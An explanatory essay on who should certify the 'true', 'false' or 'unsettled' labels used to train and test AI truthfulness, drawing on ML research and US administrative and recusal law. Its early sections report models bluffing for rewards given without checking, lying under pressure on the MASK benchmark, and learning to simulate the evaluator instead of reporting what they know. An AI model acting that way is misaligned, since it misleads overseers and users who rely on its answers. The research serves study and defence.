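# Who should certify ground truth for AI truthfulness training and evaluation

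## What ground truth is and how it enters training and testing

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that developers (the companies that build models) treat as correct when they train or test a model. For a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, it is a list of the animal in each photograph. For a language model, which produces text in reply to questions, it is a set of claims or questions, each with a verdict such as true, false or unsettled. Each verdict is called a label. The certifier is the person or body whose verdict is final for training or testing. Developers often fill that role themselves or hand it to contractors and other models.

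In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue that a human team always decides how to define the problem and what counts as a solution. They are objecting to the everyday picture of ground truth as a stable body of facts that anyone could observe. Their objection holds even for quite ordinary labels.

### How a label is made

A labeller first decides what a claim means. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives the example of "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. The labeller then looks for evidence, decides how accurate the claim must be to count as true, and records a verdict. When thousands of claims need labels, a labelling rule settles some of these decisions in advance. It might require labellers to use the latest figure from a national statistics office, or to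 mark a medical claim as unsettled when the main reviews disagree.

Many labels mix truth with other qualities. OpenAI used 40 English-speaking workers to label responses for InstructGPT, a 2022 model closely related to ChatGPT. According to Munn and colleagues, each worker saw a prompt with several sample responses and picked the best, under instructions to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The workers disagreed with one another significantly. Because they were not judging truth alone, workers can choose a fluent wrong answer under this method. *EvidenceRL* (2026) cites earlier research finding that human feedback often rewards plausibility over verifiability.

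Developers and researchers have since moved part of the work to programs. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares two automated rewards for long answers. The first splits the answer into separate claims and scores it by the share that a checker finds supported, with extra terms for detail and relevance. The second checks the answer against retrieved documents and gives either full reward or none. An answer with nine supported claims and one that the documents contradict therefore scores 0.9 on the first reward, before the extra terms, and 0 on the second. Such a system still has a certifier, because the labels now depend on whoever chooses the documents and on the model that judges support.

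### Where the label acts

In training, a developer can use a label as an example by putting the claim and its verdict into the text that the model learns to imitate. A label can also set a reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes the widely used method named in its title. The model produces a group of answers to one question, and a program scores each answer by comparing it with the label. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely, with larger adjustments for scores further from the average.

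Suppose a question asks for the constitutional capital of Bolivia. The answer is Sucre, but a hurried labeller has recorded La Paz, where the government sits. If the reward is 1 for matching the label, −1 for a mismatch and 0 for "I don't know", a model is penalised for answering Sucre. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tests schemes of this type and reports that a reward of roughly −0.25 to 0.3 for abstaining reduced wrong answers on multiple-choice tests without a severe loss of accuracy.

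| Answer | Times given | Reward, wrong label | Distance from average | Reward, corrected label | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sucre | 3 | −1 | −1.125 | 1 | +1.125 |
| La Paz | 4 | 1 | +0.875 | −1 | −0.875 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.125 |

The wrong label reverses every push that training gives the model. The model gave the right answer in three of eight samples, and training now makes that answer rarer. Training also penalizes admitting ignorance less than answering correctly. The Bolivian label produces both what *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls false negatives, correct answers that receive zero or negative reward, and false positives, incorrect answers that receive positive reward.

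In testing, the label sits in the answer key of a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that people use to compare models. A wrong label there doesn't change the model, but it can change the model's ranking. If two models score alike on ninety-nine questions out of a hundred and differ only on the Bolivia question, where the key wrongly lists La Paz, the model that answers La Paz comes out a point ahead when it should be a point behind. Published keys contain errors of this sort, and a developer who picks between versions of a model by their scores may keep the worse one.

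Researchers have disagreed about how much wrong labels harm training. Several studies had reported that models trained on wholly incorrect labels did nearly as well as models trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang examined twenty of the labels marked incorrect in one such data set and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key; in other cases the checking program had rejected a correct answer because its format was different. They removed 16.4 per cent of the set, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers, and trained a small mathematics model on those. It scored 8.5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics benchmarks than the same model trained on clean labels, and no better than when it was rewarded only for the format of its answers. The wrong labels had come from the model's own mistakes, so training often rewarded it for errors it was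 already inclined to make. This suggests that using a model to certify labels for closely related models is risky.

Ordinary human error also did damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a set of database queries, and found that training on the uncorrected originals lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent across five models. In these fields, a patient checker can find the right answer. A clean set for comparison is much harder to assemble for contested claims in medicine or history, so the size of the harm there is more uncertain.

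### Learning the certifier instead of the truth

Better labels would reduce this damage. But a model that matches every training label may still have learnt what the certifier will call true rather than what is true, because the two give the same answers on the training questions.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the worry with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow, and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers add a component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and train it on cases simple enough for human labellers to judge. Later a plan comes up in which somebody swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The system must represent the swap in some form, because it predicts the consequences correctly. A "direct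 translator", the reporter that the developers want, uses that internal information to answer "no". A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, and answers "yes".

Both reporters do perfectly on the simple cases, so the training score gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. A labeller's mistake favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake and is rewarded for it. As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider taking labels from somebody better informed, such as the person who staged the tampering. This helps, and it is a reason to give a certifier evidence that ordinary evaluators lack. But the simulator can adapt by reasoning as the best-informed human would. The two reporters then differ only on questions that no human involved understands and so cannot label.

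Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They model an evaluator that rewards the answer it thinks most probable, and an agent that acts optimally under any change in its environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and how they arise is learnable, every such agent will simulate the evaluator. Even if the training feedback is flawless, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator if the evaluator would err on some cases outside training. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's correct verdicts on code and is then given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see.

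The theorem about learnable mistakes is more directly relevant to the design of a certifying body. A model can learn a habit, such as trusting one country's agencies over another's or softening claims that embarrass a sponsor, but an isolated slip has no pattern to learn. Both theorems concern idealised agents, however, and the one about flawless feedback shows only that an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Real training methods may favour one kind of reporter for reasons that the proofs don't cover.

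Experimental evidence supports the premise that a model can hold the truth internally and still output something else. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites studies in which researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the text was misleading. The paper proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that one can ask the deployed model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator.

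Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, produced such a split on purpose. They asked small models whether a program had a bug. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward *r* only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, while "correct" earned *b* with no check. If the model finds a valid input with probability *p*, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns *pr* on average, and bluffing by answering "correct" earns *b*, so the model should stay honest when *pr*/*b* is above 1. One of their models had a *p* of 0.735, so it needed an *r* at least 1.36 times *b*. Across their experiments, no run above the threshold ended in bluffing, and runs below it did unless the model's success rate rose in time. In a parallel task in formal logic, a linear probe, which is a simple statistical readout of internal activity, could still recover the right answer from models that had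 collapsed into bluffing. Setting *r* too high also failed, since at a ratio of 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

These models were exploiting a reward given without checking, which is different from imitating a human judge. The result still matters to a certifier, because a default verdict on claims that nobody could check would also give a reward without checking.

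### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is saying what is true, while honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. A model that bluffs while its internal activity tracks the right answer seems to fail at both. As a working definition, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's "belief" to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie.

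Each MASK item contains a proposition, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, together with the correct figure, 11.4 per cent. The test first puts the model under pressure with a realistic scenario in which a false statement would serve some other goal. It then asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition calls for a yes or a no. A second language model extracts what each response asserts, and a program compares the results. A statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief shown in the model's answers to the later questions. Evasions do not count as lies, nor do cases where the model has no stable belief. The program uses the correct figure only to score the model's accuracy, by comparing its belief with ground truth.

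The four possible cases for the poverty item show which verdicts depend on the label.

| The model's belief | Its statement | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5% | above 5% | yes | yes |
| above 5% | not above 5% | no | no |
| not above 5% | not above 5% | yes | no |
| not above 5% | above 5% | no | yes |

If the label were reversed, every entry in the last column would flip, but the "Honest?" column would stay the same. An honesty test compares the model's answers with each other, so a certifier has much less to decide. Somebody still had to decide which facts were verifiable, because Ren and colleagues left out subjective and widely debated propositions. Somebody or something also has to judge what a response asserts. The automated pipeline matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4 per cent of 150 examples. The method also assumes that the model answers the neutral question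 sincerely.

In the MASK results, models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but less honest (−0.60). No leading model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. These models date from early 2025 and their scores are no guide to current systems, but the results show that a high truthfulness score cannot replace a test of honesty. Developers have conflated the two. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic defined its honesty evaluations as testing whether models gave accurate and factual information.

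Evans and colleagues give a reason not to test for honesty alone, even though doing so would remove the need for most labels. If training rewards a false statement and also requires honesty, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the statement. Only a comparison with the world outside the model would expose the error.

### The framework of "Truthful AI"

Evans and colleagues propose a standard of truthfulness that evaluators can apply without knowing everything. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods": statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. What they call the ground truth process determines whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false, using everything known about the matter, including facts that came out afterwards. A separate inquiry determines whether the system was negligent,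 for instance by comparing the statement with what other AI systems would have said in the same situation.

A panel of experts, a loose community like Wikipedia's, a prediction market (in which people bet on outcomes), or a set of AI systems could run the ground truth process. Whoever runs it has to consider how confidently a statement was made. A flat assertion that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment might fail, while a hedged version that mentions the disagreement might pass. To keep costs down, evaluators could use a cheaper procedure to predict what a full investigation would find, and investigate fully only in doubtful cases. Evans and colleagues also want the people behind the AI system to be able to present evidence, and they want many of the judgements to stay provisional.

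The framework has two uses for such evaluations. In certification, an evaluator tests the whole system before release and approves it only if it meets the standard. In adjudication, an evaluator decides whether a statement that someone challenged after release broke the standard. Measuring a rate of one negligent falsehood per thousand inputs for certification takes thousands of test inputs, and the test questions may not resemble what users ask. Adjudicators work on real conversations, but they need records of them, and a political interest that captured the adjudicating body could use it to censor individual claims.

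*Truthful AI* leaves open what kind of institution would do this well. Evans and colleagues name legal systems, Wikipedia and prediction markets as cases worth studying, and caution against anchoring too early on any single analogy.

In the sections that follow, "certify" applies to labels, not whole systems. To certify a label is to give a verdict on one claim, and developers or testers then treat that verdict as final. Certification comes before the work of both institutions in *Truthful AI*, because the body that approves a system and the body that hears a complaint both need to know which claims are true. "Adjudication" means deciding a particular dispute, such as one over a single label, on its own evidence.

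### The administrative agency as a comparison

An administrative agency is a public body that a legislature sets up to run one field of policy, such as securities markets, workplace safety or consumer protection. Many agencies in the United States combine powers that a constitution usually divides between branches of government. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, can write rules, investigate a company and vote to bring a complaint against it. An administrative law judge, who is an agency official, then hears the evidence and makes a first decision. If the losing side appeals, the commissioners decide whether the company broke the law, so they may judge a case they chose to bring.

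A developer that makes its own truthfulness tests holds powers similar to an agency's. Its staff write the labelling rules, gather the evidence, settle the labels, train the model on them and score the result. With InstructGPT, OpenAI instructed the labellers and trained the model on their judgments. The developer's conflict of interest is sharper in one respect, because it judges its own product, while an agency mostly judges outsiders. An agency also acts under a statute it did not write, and the losing party can usually go to court. Nobody hears appeals against a developer's decisions unless it has agreed to some outside check. Legislators and courts have had decades to work out restraints on agencies, including the separation of functions, which keeps those who investigate or prosecute a case from deciding it.

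## Sorting claims by how they can be settled

An agency's restraints take time and money, and most labels do not need them. No hearing is needed to establish that 17 is prime, and a hearing on whether minimum wages reduce employment could run for months without reaching an answer. The first step in designing a certifying body is therefore to sort claims by what would settle a dispute about them. A computation settles some disputes, and a document or a data series settles others. Some depend on a future event, and people can only estimate until it happens. Others persist among informed people who have all seen the same evidence.

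### Four classes and their labels

| Class | Example | What the certifier adds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable by machine | "This program sorts any list of numbers" | Confirms that the machine checked the claim in question | True or false |
| Settled by a record | "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 10 per cent" | Chooses the record, the edition and the definition | True or false, with the record named |
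| Open to a probability estimate | "The central bank will cut interest rates by June" | Fixes what would count as the event, and estimates its chance | A probability, then true or false |
| Reasonably disputed | "A high minimum wage does not reduce employment" | Confirms that the dispute is real and describes it | Unsettled, with the main positions |

Someone has to choose a record before it can settle a claim. The 11.4 per cent in the MASK item is the US Census Bureau's official poverty rate for 2020. The bureau's supplemental rate, which accounts for taxes and non-cash benefits, was about 9 per cent. The claim in the table is therefore true on the official measure and false on the supplemental one. Labelling it only "true" hides the choice of measure from anyone who later wants to challenge it. Agencies revise their figures, so the label also needs the date the certifier checked them.

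For a future event, the certifier's main job is to write down in advance what will count as the event happening. If training can wait for the event, developers can score the model on the outcome. Otherwise, the label has to be the certifier's estimate of the event's probability. Suppose the certifier puts the chance of a rate cut at 0.7 and the model gives a probability *q*. Under the Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, the model's loss is (1 − *q*)² if the cut happens and *q*² if it doesn't. By the certifier's estimate, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which equals 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)². This is 0.21 for an answer of 0.7, 0.30 for a flat "yes" and 0.70 for a flat "no". Training to minimise this expected loss pulls the model towards the certifier's estimate, including any error in it.

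Some claims about the past, such as who wrote an anonymous play, also suit an estimate. The certifier can check how much well-informed estimates differ. If most of them fall between 0.6 and 0.8, a single number is informative. If half the experts say 0.1 and the other half say 0.9, the average of 0.5 matches nobody's view, and "unsettled" is the better label.

"Unsettled" should be a finding that the certifier reaches after examining the evidence and can defend. A certifier short of time will want to apply it to every difficult claim. Models could then earn rewards without being checked, as the bluffing models did in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. Claims nobody has examined need a separate label, and developers should keep them out of training and scoring.

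### The minimum-wage example

In an example from Evans and colleagues, a flat denial that a high minimum wage causes job losses might fail certification while a hedged denial passes. The flat claim that it does cause job losses should fail too, or the certifier has taken a side. But not every claim about the minimum wage is disputed, and a single conversation can contain claims from every class.

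| Statement | Class | Label | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three per cent of 200,000 jobs is 6,000 jobs" | Machine | True | Passes |
| "The US federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour in 2020" | Record | True | Passes |
| "Teenage employment in this state will certainly be lower a year from now" | Estimate | 0.6 | Fails, as overconfident |
| "A high minimum wage does not reduce employment" | Disputed | Unsettled | Fails |
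| "A high minimum wage reduces employment" | Disputed | Unsettled | Fails |
| "Economists disagree about whether a high minimum wage reduces employment" | Record | True | Passes |

The hedged statement in the last row is a claim about the state of a debate, so the certifier can check it against published research and surveys of economists. It passes because economists do disagree. "Scientists disagree about whether smoking causes cancer" has the same form but fails, so hedging every claim would not guarantee that a model passes.

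Leaving "unsettled" out of the list of labels would harm training. Suppose a labeller has to choose between true and false, and picks "true" for the claim that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment. Under the rewards from the Bolivian example, flatly agreeing with the claim earns 1 and honestly describing the dispute earns at most 0. If the claim is labelled "unsettled" instead, flatly agreeing or disagreeing earns −1 and honestly describing the dispute earns 1.

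Evans and colleagues consider accepting any amount of doubt on questions that evaluators cannot settle, and penalising only overconfidence. This is easy to apply, but it overlooks what people infer from doubt. If a model that is plainly expert in economics says it has no idea about the minimum wage, a user may wrongly conclude that the research is worthless. A certifier can reduce the problem by recording what the dispute is about, such as the size of the increase or the choice of comparison regions, so that evaluators can mark down a hedge that misdescribes it. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to be free to propose alternative views while remaining truthful. A model could then argue for one side of the wage question, provided it presents the case as an argument.

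### What machine checking leaves to people

A certifier seems to have the least to do when a claim can be settled by mathematical proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant to prove.

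Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read announcements of computer-checked results, gives a short example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Setting all three to 0 satisfies the equation, so the Lean statement is false. This particular error would be noticed, because Lean would reject any attempted proof.

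A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced one into Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version replaces the test of equality with a subtraction, and subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. Since 6 minus 20 therefore equals 0, the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20, and likewise for every other even number from 6 up. The proof passed all six kernel checks. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 targets with ordinary integers, the pair was wrong for 999,997 of them.

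Mismatches also occur without intent to mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a hurried labeller who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have recorded all 290 as proved. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a computer-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), critics disputed whether its formal statement captured the informal one.

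The time it takes to check that a formal statement matches the intended claim depends on the statement, and hardly at all on the proof. If Lean's main library, which human experts check, already defines every term, a specialist can usually read the statement easily. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, the Xena post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family, the sporadic groups. Outsiders can also lack the computing power to check a proof by machine. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the same writer could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

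A label in this class should therefore record both the machine's result, with the software that produced it, and the name of the person who confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim. Human checks are needed outside mathematics too, because a program that marks answers against a key can reject a correct answer over its format, as Zhu and Kang found.

### The Yang–Mills committee

In the autumn of 2026, five experts did this kind of checking after OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. David Gross chaired the committee, whose other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe knew the question unusually well, having written the Millennium Prize description of it, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Witten.

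The kernel had already accepted the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question for a problem like this one is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests and accepted the proof after it passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that kernels do not check for.

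OpenAI started the process that led to the committee. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how the company approached outside experts and asked them to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to study the results. The committee says OpenAI came to it with a claim it had neither expected nor solicited. So the developer picked at least the first of the people who would judge its work. In a passage quoted in Pearl's *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (2026), OpenAI conceded that this choice shapes who gets involved first and gives some people more information than others. In its statements of 3 and 25 November, the committee names no funder and mentions no fee. It also doesn't mention an existing fund for similar work. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation had committed $15 million in money and resources to that fund in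 mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

The committee found against OpenAI on two points, which is some evidence that its members judged independently. But this is a single case, and it had eminent scientists and a worldwide audience of specialists, neither of which a certifier of routine labels would have.

The committee had the most trouble with its policy of holding back OpenAI's material while checking it, to which mathematicians objected. In an appeal on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) argued that everyone should have the same access, and that no scientific reason for delay remained once the Lean version was complete. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written proof was 1,147 pages long. The committee planned to publish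 the Lean version first. On 25 November it released everything it still had, marking each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short, fixed delay was valuable, but they concluded that the group applying such a policy should not set it, and proposed an open discussion under a professional society.

### Labelling rules and single labels

American law has long distinguished between making a policy and deciding a case, and two Supreme Court decisions about property in Denver illustrate the difference. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the adjoining land, plot by plot. The owners could send in written objections but had no chance to argue them. The Court held that they had a right to present arguments and evidence, even if only briefly and informally. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*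 (1915), Colorado officials had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent. An owner demanded a hearing and lost. Justice Holmes reasoned that people cannot all have a direct voice in a rule that applies to so many of them, and that they protect themselves through their power over those who make the rule. The paving charge in *Londoner*, by contrast, had fallen on a few people, each on individual grounds.

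In 1942, Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, distinguished adjudicative facts from legislative facts. Adjudicative facts concern the parties to a case, such as who did what, when and with what motive. Legislative facts are general facts that help an official choose a policy, such as whether a type of advertising misleads children. A trial is a good way to find adjudicative facts because the parties know their own affairs best, but they may know no more than anyone else about legislative facts.

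A labelling rule is like the tax order because it affects too many claims for any certifier to hear arguments about each one. For example, an instruction to mark medical claims as unsettled when the main reviews disagree determines thousands of labels at once. A dispute over a single label, such as whether Sucre or La Paz is the constitutional capital of Bolivia, is more like the paving charge. It depends on evidence about that one claim, and whoever challenges the label should be able to present that evidence.

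Holmes's second reason does not apply here, because users of a language model have no vote on its labelling rules, whereas Denver's property owners could vote against the politicians behind the tax. A certifier needs some substitute for that control, such as publishing each rule in draft, inviting comments and explaining its final choice, as American agencies generally do. Courts are also far more tolerant of rule-makers who have already formed opinions than of people who decide cases, and that tolerance is harder to justify when the people affected cannot vote.

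Davis's distinction is independent of the one between rules and labels. Whether a minimum wage reduces employment is a general fact, even when the certifier is deciding it for one line of an answer key. A hearing with two sides would add little to a thorough literature search and a call for written comments. Whether a named surgeon has lost her licence is a fact about one person, who probably holds the documents, so the certifier should ask her. The type of fact shows where the evidence is likely to be, while the choice between a rule and a single label determines how many other claims the decision will bind.

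Some decisions take the form of a rule but in effect judge a single party. Schwartz (1995), in *Bias in Webster and Bias in Administrative Law*, discusses telephone rate-setting, which American courts class as legislative. He argues that when an agency sets the rates of a single company, the effect on that company is virtually that of a judicial decision, so it should get a hearing like a trial. He calls a 1994 Oklahoma decision that took the opposite view a blunder. The equivalent in labelling would be a general rule against relying on drug makers' own trial reports, applied to a data set that contains only one company's reports. A certifier should check whom a rule affects in practice and let that company respond before the rule takes effect.

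### Objections to the legal comparison

Nearly every label leaves people's legal rights unaffected. The constitutional guarantee behind *Londoner* protects people when government takes their liberty or property, and a private developer takes neither by marking a claim false. The exceptions are mostly claims about identifiable people and firms, where a wrong label could train a model to repeat something damaging.

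The restraints on agencies exist partly to protect rights, but they also make decisions more accurate by keeping people from judging matters in which they have a stake. In one respect, accuracy matters more for a label than for an ordinary ruling, because a model can learn a certifier's habits and repeat them in answers to questions that no certifier saw. Accepting the objection still changes the design, because a certifier has no reason to copy procedures that exist mainly to give people a chance to be heard. How much procedure a label needs also depends on how much harm an error would do.

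The lack of parties is a more serious difficulty. A court relies on two sides with opposite interests to find the evidence and attack each other's case, but a claim about the height of Mount Everest has no such sides. A developer will challenge a label that lowers its model's score, but it has no reason to report an error that raises it. If every leading model shares a misconception with the answer key, no developer gains by pointing it out. As substitutes for parties, a certifier can pay people to argue against its draft labels and can recheck a random sample, including labels that nobody has disputed. Agencies offer less guidance on these methods.

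Courts also have to decide for one side or the other. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. A certifier that copied this practice would record "false" whenever a claim's supporters failed to prove it, and models would learn to deny things that are merely unproven. The certifier should instead record such claims as "unsettled", a verdict with no real equivalent in a civil judgment.

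Finally, scientists manage without judges. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) restate an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it, generalising it and absorbing it into their work. One could conclude that official verdicts are unnecessary, and harmful if people mistake them for this process. Correction began quickly after the October release, and EconoTimes reported three withdrawals within ten days.

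But the process that DeMillo and Lipton describe depends on human attention, and they expect the volume of manuscripts to exhaust it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested an AI reviewing tool on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem. In all 11, the tool found substantial mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. The preprints were not a random sample, but they show that errors can survive in prominent papers until somebody looks for them. Developers also train on a schedule, so if researchers correct an error two years later, the correction does not reach a model that has already learnt the old answer.

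The objection is strongest for questions that scientists are still working on. For these, the certifier should follow the field, recording "unsettled" while the dispute lasts and changing the label when it ends. Evans and colleagues warn that an official arbiter of truth could accidentally entrench beliefs, even without political capture, and they advise against basing verdicts heavily on precedent. Judges follow earlier decisions partly so that people can plan around stable law. A certifier has much less reason to do so, and its labels on scientific questions should carry a review date.

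## Testing a certifier for bias

Choosing a record and describing a dispute both take judgement, and a certifier who stands to gain from one verdict may lean towards it. Courts have long had to decide when a judge or official is too close to a case to hear it. American courts look mainly for a pecuniary interest, which is a financial stake in the outcome, and for prejudgment, which means deciding the facts before hearing them. A decision-maker with either should step aside, which lawyers call recusal. If the person refuses, a higher court may cancel the decision.

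The tests come from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which seldom applies to labels. A certifying body can still use them to identify in advance people whose judgement is likely to be unreliable.

### Financial interest

During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people for possessing alcohol, without a jury, even if the offence took place elsewhere in the county. The mayor of the village of North College Hill convicted a man named Tumey and fined him $100. The mayor also collected $12 in costs for himself, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. Such payments had added about $100 a month to his salary over seven months. The village kept half of each fine and used part of its share to pay the detectives who caught offenders.

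In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice Taft accepted that $12 would not sway every mayor. He asked whether the arrangement might tempt an average person in the mayor's position to convict without enough proof, and found that it might. Taft also objected that the mayor was responsible for the village's finances. When a majority of the voters petitioned against the "liquor court", the mayor had answered that he would keep it running if the village needed the money.

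In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that responsibility for a budget could be enough on its own to make a judge partisan. The mayor of Monroeville, also in Ohio, fined a motorist $50 for each of two traffic offences and kept none of the money, but his court brought in between 37 and 51 per cent of the village's revenue every year from 1964 to 1968. The village argued that the motorist could have had a completely new trial in another court, but the justices replied that he was entitled to a neutral judge in the first instance. A developer might similarly offer an appeal against labels made by its own staff. Since most labels are never appealed, any bias in the first verdicts would largely remain.

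Courts tolerate a more distant interest. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), fines went into the fund that paid the mayor of Xenia, who judged the cases. The U.S. Supreme Court let the conviction stand because his salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted, and he had little control over the city's finances.

*Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) concerned a federal office that collected penalties for child-labour violations and used the money to cover its enforcement costs. One of its officials had assessed $103,000 against a restaurant company. The Supreme Court found no violation of due process. The penalties came to less than 1 per cent of the office's budget, and no official's pay depended on them. The official also acted more like a prosecutor than a judge. An administrative law judge with no stake in the money heard the case and cut the total to $18,500. The decision gives some support for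 paying critics a bounty for each error they prove in a certifier's draft labels, provided that someone with no share in the bounty decides what counts as an error. The Court added that even prosecutors must keep their partisanship within limits.

A decision-maker can also profit from a ruling that removes competitors. In Alabama, a professional association accused optometrists employed by a company, Lee Optical, of unprofessional conduct for working there. The state board that would hear the charges had only independent practitioners as members, and company employees made up half of the state's optometrists. Driving them out of practice would have removed much of the board members' competition. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that this interest disqualified the whole board, although no member would have earned a fee from a guilty verdict.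 An AI developer's staff would be in the same position if they certified the labels used to score a rival's model.

The most expensive of these cases concerned a judge's gratitude to a campaign supporter. In 2002, a West Virginia jury found the coal company Massey liable to Hugh Caperton and his businesses for $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes, refused three times to step aside from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

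In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Benjamin should have stepped aside. Blankenship had done much to choose the judge in his own case, although nobody alleged a bargain and Benjamin had no financial stake in the appeal. The majority considered Blankenship's share of the total campaign spending, its apparent effect on the election, and the timing, since he could foresee the appeal when he paid. For a certifier, the facts that matter are likewise how much of its income comes from one developer and whether that developer had a model awaiting a test when it made the payment or the appointment.

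### Why the test needs no proof of motive

Benjamin said he had searched himself for bias and found none, and the majority did not dispute this. Justice Kennedy reasoned that judges can misread their own motives and that nobody else can check their self-examination. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore asked whether the average judge in Benjamin's position was likely to be neutral. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a case about officials who both investigate and judge, it had described the threshold as a probability of actual bias "too high to be constitutionally tolerable". It has never put a number on that probability. An advantage of this approach is that asking somebody to step aside does not accuse them of anything.

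Several justices have objected to using a probability of bias as the test. Dissenting in the Monroeville case, Justice White thought the majority had to assume that mayors would often break their oaths, which he was unwilling to do. In *Caperton*, Chief Justice Roberts complained that a probability of bias was too vague to tell judges when to withdraw. Redish and McCall's *Due Process, Free Expression, and the Administrative State* proposes fixed rules that exclude whole categories of people in advance. Such rules would exclude some people who could have judged fairly, but Redish and McCall prefer them to a case-by-case inquiry because decision-makers often fail to recognise their own biases.

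A certifying body has good reason to exclude labellers by fixed rules. It settles thousands of labels and cannot investigate the state of mind behind each one. If it excludes a fair labeller by mistake, it usually only has to find another, but a biased labeller makes consistent errors, which a model can learn, as Friedl and colleagues showed. Fixed rules also let people know before they apply whether they qualify.

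The constitutional test is a minimum. Kennedy pointed out that almost every state already told its judges to avoid even the appearance of impropriety, and evaluators can adopt conflict policies stricter than the courts require.

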